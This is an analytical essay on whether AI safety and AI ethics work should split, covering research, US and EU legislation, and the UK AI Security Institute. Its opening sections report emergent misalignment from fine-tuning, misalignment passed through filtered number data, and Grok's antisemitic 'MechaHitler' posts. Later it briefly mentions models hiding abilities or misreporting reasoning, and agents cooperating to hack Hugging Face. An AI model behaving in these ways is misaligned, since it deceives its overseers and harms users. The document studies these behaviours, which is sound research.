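Interfering with the persona during training can also increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a paper by Drake and Eberstadt, who blocked a persona-related pattern throughout a light form of fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random pattern. But when they steered a full fine-tuning run away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. They attribute this to the training process overcompensating for the steering.

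*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how easily developers can reverse this misalignment. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated misaligned answers from their GPT-4o model by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the original fault, worked almost as well. When Rao and colleagues trained a smaller model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, it also seemed to recover almost at once. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the lengths similar. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so their result is a warning about method and does not refute OpenAI's.

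Rao and colleagues also found that the misaligned model responded to openly harmful requests much as it had before, but had become worse at answering innocent questions. Such a model could pass both a content team's test of whether it refuses to write hate speech and another team's test for dangerous skills.

Filtering the training data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training on the remaining numbers could still cause misalignment, even though a moderator would have found nothing offensive in them.

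None of these critics failed to reproduce emergent misalignment, but their results support a narrower claim than the early headlines made: training on bad content can affect a model's other behaviour, mostly in situations that resemble the training data. A remedy for one case may also not help with another.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic messages. It praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Under this report's definitions, this was a content harm unrelated to weapons.

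The Grok incident was also a failure of control in an ordinary sense, because the system did something its makers said they had not intended. xAI apologized four days later and blamed a change to the code that fed instructions to Grok, not the language model itself. According to the company, the change was live for 16 hours and made the chatbot imitate X users' posts, including extremist ones. The new instructions were to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

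xAI's account is that of an interested party. If it is accurate, however, Grok was not a case of emergent misalignment, which comes from training. Li and colleagues found that the two behave differently: models that they had merely instructed to be evil did not show the consistent link between harmfulness and distance from the training data.

The Grok case is more useful as a test of what an institute's remit should cover. xAI wanted a chatbot that was less cautious about giving offence and got one that praised Hitler, so a small change in instructions had a much larger effect than the company expected. People who study loss of control want to know how often this happens, how quickly a company notices and how long it takes to reverse the change. An institute that is not allowed to examine hate speech may have to ignore a well-documented example. However, xAI could switch Grok off, so we can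 learn little from the case about systems that resist being switched off.

### Where the methods differ

Some catastrophic-risk work shares few methods with ethics work. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which steps are difficult and which are already described in textbooks. Few people have that knowledge, and governments restrict some of it. The evaluators may also have to keep their results secret, since a detailed account of what the model got right could serve as instructions. Fairness researchers usually want to publish their results so that the people affected can challenge them.

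Deception by a model also lacks a close counterpart in fairness testing. A hiring program doesn't recognise an audit and treat applicants better until it ends. The nearest comparison is a company that rigs its product to pass inspections, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, but there investigators could look for the people who gave the orders. Safety researchers have to consider whether a model might hide an ability or misreport its reasoning without being told to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some concerns appear almost exclusively in the safety literature, including collusion between AI systems and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.

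Much fairness work is not about models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list algorithmic management in the workplace, data collection without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions as concerns found mostly in AI ethics. A rejected tenant may need a legal right to see her file, which training a model from feedback cannot give her. The safety literature also has almost no methods for involving affected people in designing a system.

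### What the two bibliometric studies measured

Two studies of published papers are the main statistical evidence of a gap between the fields. Both measure whether researchers work with or write about one another, not whether they use the same methods.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* narrowed 102,329 conference papers to 6,442 on safety or ethics, then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, a higher share than random labels would produce.

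The figure probably overstates the separation. About 51% of the authors in the network were "mixed", meaning their papers contained keywords from both fields. The published percentages for safety researchers (73.5%), ethics researchers (68.2%) and everyone together (83.1%) fit exactly if the calculation counted only links within safety, within ethics and between the two. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one field. If they left them out, the headline figure excludes the half of the network most likely to link the two fields.

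Roytburg and Miller's other well-known result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any co-author network, a few people with many collaborators connect most of the others, so very little of this concentration has to do with safety and ethics.

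The two fields are slightly separated. In the study, five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were random. They connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics is a loosely connected field, and its members are about as far from one another as from safety researchers.

The study's keyword lists cannot measure how much technique the two fields share, because they assign some of the shared methods to one side in advance. The safety list includes human feedback, red-teaming and safety filters. People apply these methods to several of the harms covered by the ethics list, which includes hate speech, content moderation and bias detection. A paper on using human feedback to reduce hate speech would count as mixed if its abstract named both, but as purely safety if it named only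 the method.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers collected by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main conferences on AI ethics, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field and one for how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, and 95.4% of all the papers scored as disengaged.

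Like the collaboration figure, this one measures how much the two fields talk to each other. A paper that uses human feedback to make a chatbot fairer counts as disengaged if it never discusses AI safety, even if it borrows methods from safety research. Agreement between the language model and the two researchers was at first only moderate on the 272 papers the researchers checked. It became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement was not fully independent.

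The two fields mostly share techniques without discussing it, and the few papers that engage with the other field tend to discuss values rather than engineering. Of the 59 papers that combine the two fields' ideas most closely, about 30% deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

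From the papers that do engage, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew five problems on which joint work would help:

- what a test can prove, since researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what they claim to
- how safeguards interfere with one another, for example when protecting a model against attack makes it harder to protect private data
- how open AI models should be, on which the engaged papers disagree
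- whether many AI systems that are safe singly are safe together, a subject that only six of the engaged papers discuss
- how public authorities can oversee companies that are racing one another

The fourth item has become more pressing since OpenAI's agents cooperated to hack Hugging Face. It also interests ethics researchers, because if many employers buy hiring software built on the same model, a fault in that model could lead all of them to reject the same applicant.

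### What a split would cost

Giving the two kinds of work separate vocabularies would do the least harm, because a method for training models works the same whatever its users call their field. Researchers may have more trouble finding each other's papers, but they already have that trouble even though they share the name "AI safety" at least some of the time.

Splitting the funding would do more harm, because nobody knows beforehand which harmless-looking project will turn out to matter. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without looking for it. Others have since produced it by training models on unpopular tastes in art and music, a subject that neither camp had any reason to fund. Donors that fund only proposals with a stated link to catastrophe, or only work on present harms, will miss some findings of this kind. Grants for general research on how models learn from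 their training data would avoid the problem, whether they were labelled safety or ethics.

The harm from separating teams depends on where they work. Inside a company, every team changes the same model, so a filter for toxic speech, a batch of medical data and a set of rewards for coding all affect one another. Teams that do not compare results may undo each other's work or miss a fault that appears only outside their own tests. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that AI companies should not divide ethics from safety, at least among the people who train the models.

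Public institutes mostly test models that other people have trained, so they can divide the work more safely. A laboratory that tests models for biological weapons risks loses little if experts on tenant screening work elsewhere. But some subjects belong to both fields, such as the UK institute's research on persuasion, and an institute that stopped working on all present harms would find it harder to investigate a case like Grok.

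## Which allies separation loses and gains

The political argument for separation assumes that work on catastrophic risk will gain more supporters on the right than it loses on the left. Two federal bills from 2026, written by the same two members of Congress, offer some evidence. The second dealt only with catastrophic risk. But both bills also restricted what states could do about AI, and most groups that opposed the first objected mainly to that restriction.

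### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and asked for comments. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mostly on severe risks, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

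The draft put binding duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained one of the most powerful models. Each would have to publish a plan for managing its most severe risks, disclose its risk assessments before releasing a new model, and hire licensed outside auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft counted a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

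The draft also covered fraud, cybersecurity, schools, research and the effects of AI on jobs, but it required little of companies except on catastrophic risk. On labelling AI-made images, for example, it directed the standards agency NIST to develop voluntary standards.

In return, the federal government would, for three years, preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a company does before release, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would also preserve product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

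Supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law would survive the draft. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the draft would affect a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The office also said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought a court would go much further. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on the use of AI might be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

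Bullock's list of laws that the draft would almost certainly override included Colorado's replacement AI law, which was already much weaker than the original. It also included a Texas law against developing AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, so conservatives who wanted such laws also had something to lose.

### Who opposed the draft, and why

On 18 June more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. They included unions, parents' groups, musicians, environmentalists and organisations that fight human trafficking. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories called some provisions worthwhile, including transparency from the largest developers, and said Congress could pass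 those on their own merits. They described the override as "the heart of this proposal" and the rest as wrapping.

The groups mainly argued that developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training, so nearly any rule about how a model behaves is also a rule about its development. Their examples were a model that explains how to build a bioweapon, one that generates sexual images of children, and an algorithm that denies loans because of race. The argument is overstated, because developers can also filter a model's output, but the groups noted that AI companies treat such filters as a weak last defence. They also feared that companies would sue over almost any state AI law, and that an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court ruled.

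The letter is a good example of an incompletely theorised agreement. Its signatories included AI Now, Data & Society and the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, but also the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. In 2023 Data & Society's policy director had urged people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist the slogan "safe AI". By 2026 the organisation was willing to sign a letter warning of bioweapons and biased lending on the same page. The groups agreed on stopping a bill, but to write one they would have to decide which of their concerns came first.

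Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, said she would applaud any serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept tying the hands of states, MeriTalk reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI regulation, also objected to the override. Its president, Brad Carson, called tying state lawmakers' hands "a generational mistake".

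The override also had critics on the right. Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote shows that overriding state laws can lose votes in both parties, whatever the bill is called. However, that ban came with almost no federal rules to replace the state laws, unlike the 2026 draft, so the vote does not show how senators would treat a bill with more federal rules.

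Some critics did complain that the draft was too narrow. Ted Lieu of California, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said it would not work "because there's a lot of issues it does not cover" (860 AM The Answer, *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). He and his fellow co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Ben Winters said the draft did nothing to protect people's data, money, livelihoods or communities, and also objected to the override.

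The table separates the two complaints. A dash means that the critic's statement, as published or reported, did not raise the point.

| Critic | Objected to overriding state laws | Objected to gaps in the federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress and over 130 groups | Yes | Yes, because no company would have to make its product safe |
| AFL-CIO | Yes | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | – |
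| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes, though it liked the audits | – |
| Bullock | Yes | Yes, on whistleblowers and enforcement |
| Consumer Federation of America | Yes | Yes, on most present harms |
| Ted Lieu | – | Yes, on the number of issues left out |

Almost everyone objected to the override. Those who objected to gaps in the bill wanted different things, and only some wanted it to cover present harms. Bullock's two complaints were about catastrophic risk.

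A narrow federal bill creates opponents when it cancels more state protections than it replaces. Bullock argued that it made no political sense to cancel state child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in exchange for a bill with good rules on frontier models and none on child safety. If a federal law instead required companies to report dangerous incidents and cancelled only the state laws on reporting them, it would be just as narrow, but child-safety groups would lose nothing. Bullock called this "one-to-one preemption" and predicted that most of the AI safety community, and several other opponents, would then support the bill or stay neutral.

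### What civil-rights groups asked for

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, did not sign the Demand Progress letter, but it had opposed federal overrides before the draft existed. In June 2025 it urged senators to remove the ten-year ban (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2025). More than 50 groups joined it, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

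Its president, Maya Wiley, explained the objection when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order* quotes her as saying that civil-rights advocates could not accept such an order "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of". A bill with strong federal rules against discrimination might therefore have met part of her objection.

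The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (July 2026) asks that civil-rights protections be the foundation of any comprehensive AI law, including mandatory bias tests, independent audits, privacy rules and a right for individuals to sue. The coalition also wants Congress to include disparate impact liability, under which a company can be liable for a practice that harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An applicant rejected by software would find it nearly impossible to prove intent, since the software has none and its makers may not know what it does.

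The letter also opposed any preemption. It did not name the June draft or its successor, but a bill confined to catastrophic risk would not meet the letter's terms. *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), published by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights on 5 August, repeated the demand for protection from bias. It welcomed the Senate's decision to take up some AI bills but called the session a missed opportunity. These groups may therefore neither help nor actively oppose a narrow bill.

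Carson's group, ARI, also signed the July letter, which asked Democrats to put civil rights at the centre of AI law. Two months later, Carson suggested that a bill might have to drop everything except existential risk. These positions are compatible, since lobbyists can accept less than they ask for. They suggest that an organisation can favour narrowing a particular bill without distancing itself from civil-rights groups. It is unclear how those groups would respond if ARI backed the narrower bill.

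### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which carried over the draft's rules on the most advanced models. Eleven other bills carried most of the rest of the draft. One reason for the split, according to Saxena, is that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. This argument for narrowing has nothing to do with "woke AI", and it also allows the bills to be recombined, which Obernolte said in September could happen for a floor vote in December.

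The FRONTIER Act's basic tier covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its top tier covered companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These companies would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether they were reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If the assessors found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

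The bill also narrowed the override. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. They would keep their general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, and laws that protect minors. This was close to Bullock's one-to-one exchange.

Catastrophic-risk specialists much preferred the FRONTIER Act to the June draft. Bullock had judged the draft worse than no bill, but he called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it meaningfully better than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the audits and the narrower override. The bill's subject had also narrowed, but Bullock's earlier complaint was about the override,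 so the change to the override probably mattered most to him.

Trahan's office quoted nine organisations in support of the bill, none of which was a civil-rights group or a union. This is weak evidence of who supported it, since sponsors choose whom to quote and the bill was less than a week old. Still, groups whose main concerns the bill left out had no obvious reason to work to pass it.

The bill gained less support on the right than the theory behind narrowing would predict. Two Republicans and two Democrats besides the authors had supported the June draft, and the same four sponsored the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced. The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, praised the bill for leaving most of the AI industry alone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott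 Franklin, one of the two Republicans, also liked that it covered only a handful of companies. Neither the foundation nor Franklin mentioned bias or speech.

"Narrow" can mean that a bill covers few companies or that it covers few harms. These Republicans praised the first kind. A bill could require the ten largest AI companies to test for both bioweapons and racial discrimination without covering any start-ups. Nobody offered these Republicans such a bill, so whether they would support it is unknown.

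On 19 November Trahan released a summary of another revision to the bill. The revision turned the override into a federal floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

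Trahan's rewrite kept the bill's subject but gave up most of its preemption. That may satisfy the AFL-CIO and many of the groups that signed the June letter, but it could lose the support of Obernolte, the bill's Republican author. If so, the cause would be the reduced preemption, since the bill's subject stayed as narrow as he had wanted.

### The European code

The European Union is a clearer example of narrowing because no override was involved. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) pose "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies would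 only consider.

Rights groups protested to the European Commission, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the narrower list. Its four specified risks are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When companies look for other risks, they must still consider broader types, including threats to fundamental rights.

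Narrowing therefore cost the code some goodwill among people who had supported the law behind it. The gain among companies was mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the narrowed list. Separationists can cite xAI as a company that accepted rules on catastrophe while rejecting others, but it objected to the copyright rules, so its choice does not show that it would have refused to test for discrimination.

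### A coalition without narrowing

The Future of Life Institute tried the opposite strategy in March 2026. Its founder, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint statement by conservatives, progressives, unions and religious groups. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, the declaration has 34 principles under five headings: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal liberty, and corporate accountability.

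Its demands include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Labels address a content harm, so the institute did not have to limit the coalition to extinction risk to bring in conservatives. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. Individual supporters included Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service.

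The civil-rights movement is much less visible. TAG24 names unions, consumer advocates, churches and scientists among the supporters, but no civil-rights organisation, and none of the five headings mentions discrimination. TAG24 lists only some supporters, so some civil-rights groups may have signed. If the large ones did not, the declaration would show that catastrophic-risk groups can work with the left on labour and corporate power while leaving race aside. This partial separation might be the form that loses the fewest conservative allies.

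Signing a declaration does not commit an organization to support a later bill. The American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen both signed the declaration in March, then signed the letter against the Great American AI Act in June. Their alliance with the Future of Life Institute did not persuade them to accept a bill on catastrophic risk that also overrode state laws. This is unsurprising, though supporters of broad coalitions sometimes talk as if goodwill from one document carries over to the next.

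Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people worried about extinction need a coalition of this kind because too few people turn out over extinction alone. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The essay reports that AI safety advocates have long feared that attention to ordinary concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, thinks those concerns can bring people in. People feel them first, he said, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

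The 2026 bills do not support the fear. The June draft covered schools, jobs and fraud as well as catastrophic risk, and the next version strengthened the catastrophic-risk provisions. However, the draft left out the civil-rights provisions that the Leadership Conference wanted, which would have been the hardest for Republicans to accept. McCoy's job is some evidence for the value of allies on the left, since a conservative-led group evidently thinks they are worth recruiting.

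### Counting the votes

A simple rule can show when narrowing would help a bill. Let G be the number of votes it gains if the "woke" label is what repels opponents, p the chance that the label is in fact what repels them, and L the number of votes it loses among people who wanted the bill to cover more. With probability p, narrowing changes the total by G − L. With probability 1 − p, nobody new comes over, and the total changes by −L. On average the change is

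p(G − L) − (1 − p)L = pG − L.

Narrowing therefore adds votes on average when p × G is greater than L. The value of p depends on whether politicians dislike the label or regulation itself. This is easiest to judge from what happened to bodies that changed their names or remits.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 in the Senate that meets in January 2027, following the November 2026 elections. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a bill that every Democrat supports still needs four Republican votes.

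The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a broad bill has the support of all 56 Democrats and no Republicans. Narrowing it would lose three Democrats (L = 3). It would also attract eight Republicans (G = 8) if the label is the obstacle, which has a 50% chance of being true (p = 0.5). Then p × G is 4, which is more than L, so the rule favours narrowing. The expected number of supporters rises from 56 to 57.

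But 57 votes are not enough to end debate, and the narrow bill cannot get exactly 57 under these assumptions. It gets either 61 votes and passes, or 53 and fails. The chance of reaching 60 is what matters, and the rule can get that chance wrong in both directions, as three versions of the example show.

| | Votes for the broad bill | Votes for the narrow bill if the label is the obstacle | Votes for the narrow bill if it is not | Does p × G exceed L? | Chance of reaching 60, broad then narrow |
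|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 56 | 61 | 53 | Yes (4 > 3) | 0%, then 50% |
| p = 0.3 | 56 | 61 | 53 | No (2.4 < 3) | 0%, then 30% |
| p = 0.5, five Republicans already in favour | 61 | 66 | 58 | Yes (4 > 3) | 100%, then 50% |

In the second row, narrowing loses votes on average but is still the better choice for someone who cares only about passing the bill, because the broad version has no chance. In the third row, narrowing gains votes on average but halves the chance of success. A bill that already has enough Republicans should stay broad. Narrowing a bill that falls short can help only if G − L can cover the gap, which with 56 Democrats means a net gain of at least four.

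Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Starting from 56 votes and losing three Democrats, the narrow bill would need 14 Republicans, not the eight in the example. In the House, an override would take 290 votes if everyone voted. Democrats won at least 259 seats, so the bill would need up to 31 Republicans even if it lost no Democrats.

In practice, a bill probably needs Trump's signature. In September he called the risks of AI a hoax, so a veto is likely but not certain. Bullock noted that some senior officials had dismissed such concerns for months but considered mandatory licensing of frontier models after the Mythos announcement. If Trump did sign a bill, he might well insist that it override state laws, because his administration has pursued a single national standard for AI since at least December 2025.

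Suppose, again for illustration, that preempting state laws drove away six more Democrats. The narrow bill would fall from 61 votes to 55, even if its drafters were right about the label. Someone who looked only at the result might conclude that all nine Democrats had left because the bill ignored bias, when six had left because it overrode their states' laws. A negotiator could win those six back with a floor like Trahan's, without changing the bill's subject, but might lose Republicans who wanted the override.

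A committee chair who wants civil-rights protections can also stop a narrow bill without voting against it, so vote counts understate what a bill can lose. The Democrats who take over the House in January will decide which bills get a hearing, and Lieu's commission planned to have its own framework by the end of the year. Catastrophic-risk groups that put all their effort into Republicans before the election now need more support from Democrats and the coalitions they listen to.

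This applies even more in the states. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues thought states might move faster than Congress. In these states, Democrats can usually pass a bill without Republican votes, and a Democratic governor signs it. Narrowing a bill might gain Republican votes, but its sponsors have little use for them, and any votes they lose come from the Democrats they need to pass it.

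## Whether narrowing under pressure is capitulation: the UK institute

The charge of capitulation concerns what other people conclude from a decision. Suppose politicians attack a public body for studying discrimination, and the body drops the subject even though discrimination is at least as common as before. Opponents of separation expect this to do harm in three ways. The politicians learn that attacks work, and may attack the next subject they dislike. Dropping the subject also makes fairness look like a partisan cause, which leaves anyone who still works on it more exposed to attack. And people who relied on the work trust the body less, so they are less likely to defend it later.

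None of this shows that the old remit was a good one. A body may have taken on too much, and keeping a bad remit only to defy its critics would still let them decide what it does. Calling a decision to narrow capitulation requires evidence about why the body narrowed and what happened to the work it gave up. The British institute is a useful case because it changed its name and remit on the same day, and almost two years of later work show what the change meant in practice.

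### The change in February 2025

The institute was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risk. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

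The UK government's founding paper for the institute proposed tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which would build on the work of outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society. It also listed a technique for finding bias in training data as a possible project. According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the UK institute later invited grant applications on such subjects, including AI that reinforces social biases in transport or the emergency services.

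A Labour government narrowed the remit that a Conservative government had set. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, at which JD Vance had spoken. Days later, on 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

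Ministers and officials presented the change as a clarification. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". The founding paper contradicts the claim about bias, because it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities".

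Freedom of speech appears nowhere in that list, so the spokesperson was right that it had not been a priority, but this also makes it an odd thing for the government to rule out. The phrase fits the American dispute over content moderation, which many conservatives regard as censorship, better than anything the institute had planned to test. That is a reason to suspect the announcement was aimed at an American audience, though British politicians argue about free speech too.

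Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI institute, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with such harms.

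Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, said that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

Kyle gave his answer ten days after the announcement. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was already addressing bias and freedom of speech in other ways. He named two:

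- the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination
- the department's work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that AI systems do what their makers claim

Kyle also kept loss of control in the institute's remit. Meyer had reported that the institute no longer seemed to be working on AI "running amok". In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and said the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves.

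### How much pressure there was

Meyer thought the new mission was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. He based this on the sequence of events. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier, many people thought the Paris declaration's references to inclusive AI had guaranteed that the US would refuse to sign, and then Britain refused as well. The government said it did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

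This sequence does not prove that Washington asked for anything. The government also had domestic reasons for the change. It had just published a plan to speed up the use of AI, and the press release promised that greater public confidence would bring economic growth. A minister who wanted to appear tough on crime and friendly to business might have issued the same release if Kamala Harris had won.

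Still, the institute was easy to pressure. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and the most important companies are American. Even without a threat, British officials could see that annoying the US government might lose the institute its access. The institute did lose access in September 2026, for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked AI companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

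The September request had nothing to do with bias, which the institute had dropped as a subject 19 months earlier. The request shows how much influence Washington had, but not that Washington used that influence in February 2025.

The best available evidence of motive is therefore indirect. Three signs can help to distinguish specialisation, where a body gives up some subjects in order to do others better, from capitulation:

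- People were arguing for a narrower remit before the pressure began.
- The dropped work found a home where someone could continue it.
- The work itself changed in a way that matches the stated reason for narrowing.

A decision can show one of these signs without the others. The first sign alone is weak evidence, because a minister may use a sound, long-standing argument as an excuse.

### Arguments for narrowing before 2025

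The argument for a narrow institute predates Trump's second term. In March 2024, Albergotti criticised the breadth of the US institute's mandate, and Alondra Nelson complained that the British were narrowing the term. Because Nelson was a critic, her complaint gives some support to Hogarth's claim that the UK institute had always leaned towards security.

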